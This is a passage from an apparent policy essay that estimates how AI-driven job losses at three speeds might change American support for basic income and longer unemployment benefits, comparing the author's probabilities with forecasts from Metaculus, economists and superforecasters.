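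Who pays could matter more than the change in opinion. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 401 members of the American public about paying every adult citizen $1,000 a month from a 15% value-added tax. Of these, 47.9% were in favour, 30.3% were against and the rest were unsure. In the Data for Progress poll, 59% of voters supported a basic income funded by AI companies. The 11-point gap is five times the central estimate of the change in opinion, although differences between the two surveys may explain some of it.

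The 47.9% is also well above the 32% of Americans who, in 2019, both wanted a basic income and said they would pay higher taxes for it. Opinion may have changed since then, but the newer survey may also have raised support by asking people to think at length about what AI could do to the economy. If a campaign reduced support by 6 points, as in California's vote on billionaires, this version would have about 42%. Adding 2 points for the job losses would not be enough to pass it.

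### The same job losses at three speeds

The three scenarios below each remove a tenth of American jobs, or 16.4 million, starting in January 2027. In the first, the losses are spread over ten years. Many voters might not notice them, because about 1.6 million jobs a year is roughly what American employers cut through layoffs in an ordinary month. In the second, the losses take three years, a somewhat faster pace than in 2008 and 2009. In the third, they all happen within a year.

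| Change in support, in points | Ten years (after the first five) | Three years (at the end) | One year (at the end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly displaced | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Newly exposed | +0.8 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Response to national news | 0 | +2 | +5 |
| Response to help already given | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Total | +1.1 | +2.1 | +4.1 |

The value of +5 for a sudden shock is a guess. It is higher than the change in British attitudes to benefits during the pandemic because people who lost their jobs to AI would have less reason to expect them back. It could easily be too high if voters expected to pay for the help. The value for help already given is larger in this scenario because Congress would probably act within months.

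Even a 4-point shift in a year would be fast for American public opinion. It could decide a close vote, but the United States has no national referendums, so the shift could affect federal policy only through Congress and the president.

### The chance of a law within five years

The table gives the author's judgement of how likely each policy is to become federal law by the end of 2031 if the scenario happens. The first policy adds at least 13 weeks to unemployment benefits. The second pays cash to displaced workers or to most households until a fixed end date. The third pays every adult at least $500 a month, permanently.

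| Policy | Ten years | Three years | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment insurance | 30–50% | 75–90% | 90–97% |
| Temporary emergency payment | 10–25% | 50–75% | 85–95% |
| Permanent basic income | 0.5–2% | 2–6% | 3–10% |

Longer unemployment insurance comes first because it needs no new majority or agency. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out that the program already exists in all 50 states, while a universal payment would need new rules on eligibility and oversight. Congress lengthened benefits after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and again in 2020.

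Support also seems to hold when people are told that a policy would raise taxes. Karger and colleagues described a generous version for workers displaced by automation, which would pay 75% of their former salary for up to 18 months and raise payroll taxes on employers. 64% of the public supported it and 16% opposed it.

If the job losses are spread over ten years, Congress may see no emergency. An ordinary recession would be its most likely reason to act and could also concentrate the losses, so the chance that Congress acts in this scenario is still 30% to 50%.

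Whether Congress approves an emergency payment depends more on how quickly jobs are lost. It approved one within weeks in 2020, and a loss of 16 million jobs in a year would put Congress under similar pressure. But output fell in 2020, whereas it might keep growing in an AI shock. Some members of Congress would then argue that unemployment benefits were enough because the economy was still growing.

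A basic income would probably become law only after a party campaigned on it and won. In the three-year scenario, suppose there is a 15% chance that a major party makes it a central promise, a 35% chance that this party then wins the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2028, and a 60% chance that it then passes the law by the end of 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 3% chance that all three happen. For the sudden shock, 25% and 70% seem more reasonable for the first and last steps, which gives about 6% if the middle step stays at 35%. For the slow scenario, 5% and 50% give about 1%.

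The cost makes even the last step difficult. Paying $1,000 a month to roughly 240 million adult citizens would cost almost $3 trillion a year. A legislature worried about displaced workers could instead pay $20,000 a year to a tenth of workers for about a ninth of that amount.

A temporary payment could become permanent, but recent experience suggests that it might not. In the second half of 2021 the US government sent monthly payments to most families with children, and Congress then let them lapse. Emergency help could also make a basic income less likely by removing the most visible hardship.

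### How likely outside forecasters think job losses are

Most forecasters don't expect AI to remove a tenth of American jobs by 2030. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines predictions from members of a forecasting platform. On 5 December 2026, its median forecast was that US employment would be 0.9% lower in 2030 than in 2025, with a one in four chance of a fall of more than 6.2%. For 2035, the median was a fall of 2.2%, with a one in four chance of more than 11.3%.

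The median forecast was that employment would rise 0.7% by 2035 if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. Metaculus forecasters therefore seem to expect further AI progress to reduce employment by about 3%. These figures measure total employment, so AI could displace many more workers than they suggest. If AI replaced a tenth of workers and most of them found other jobs, total employment might hardly change.

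Economists in the study by Karger and colleagues expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by then. On average, they gave such rapid progress a 14% chance. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that in that case they also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to drop from 62.6% to 59.1%, which the unemployment rate would not capture.

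In a May 2026 poll, a panel of US economists was "rather unsure" whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in rich countries over ten years, according to Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026).

### How likely they think the policies are

Karger and colleagues also asked how likely the United States was to adopt each policy, or a similar one, by the end of 2026. They surveyed people between October 2025 and February 2026, so the forecasts covered about a year. The table also converts these forecasts to five-year chances by assuming the same chance every year. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

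| Group | Basic income by end of 2026 | Over five years | Richer unemployment insurance by end of 2026 | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.4% | 2% | 10% | 41% |
| AI experts | 1.8% | 9% | 10% | 41% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| General public | 5% | 23% | 15% | 56% |

These forecasts don't assume large job losses, so comparing them with the author's requires a probability for each scenario. Based on the Metaculus employment figures, reasonable probabilities are about 25% for the slow scenario, 10% for the three-year one and 2% for the sudden one. That leaves 63% for no large loss, in which case a basic income might have a 0.5% chance and longer unemployment insurance 30%. Using the middle of each range in the author's table, the overall chance is about 1% for a basic income and 39% for longer unemployment insurance.

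The basic income estimate falls between the superforecasters' and the economists'. For unemployment insurance, 39% is close to the economists' figure and far above the superforecasters' 5%. The policies differ, since adding 13 weeks is much easier than replacing 75% of pay for 18 months, but that may not explain the whole gap. The superforecasters gave low chances to all six policies in the study, so the author's estimates may be too high for anything that needs Congress to act without a crisis.

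On a Metaculus question opened in 2024, 60 forecasters gave a 5% chance that the United States, Britain, China or an EU member would enact a basic income before 2030. That covers 30 countries, so the chance for the United States alone should be well below 5%. The forecast isn't conditional on large job losses, so it is a better guide to normal times than to the scenarios.

Many of the people Karger and colleagues surveyed thought that rapid AI progress would make new policies more likely in the long run, and some thought it would make a basic income inevitable. One economist found it hard to imagine a functioning democracy in which voters did not demand redistribution after a large fall in employment. American opinion after 2008 gives reason to doubt that voters would do so while nine workers in ten still have their jobs. The economist's view is more plausible if AI displaces half of all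 workers. Displaced people would then make up about 30% of adults and by themselves add 3 to 6 points to national support for redistribution, and few of those still employed could feel safe.
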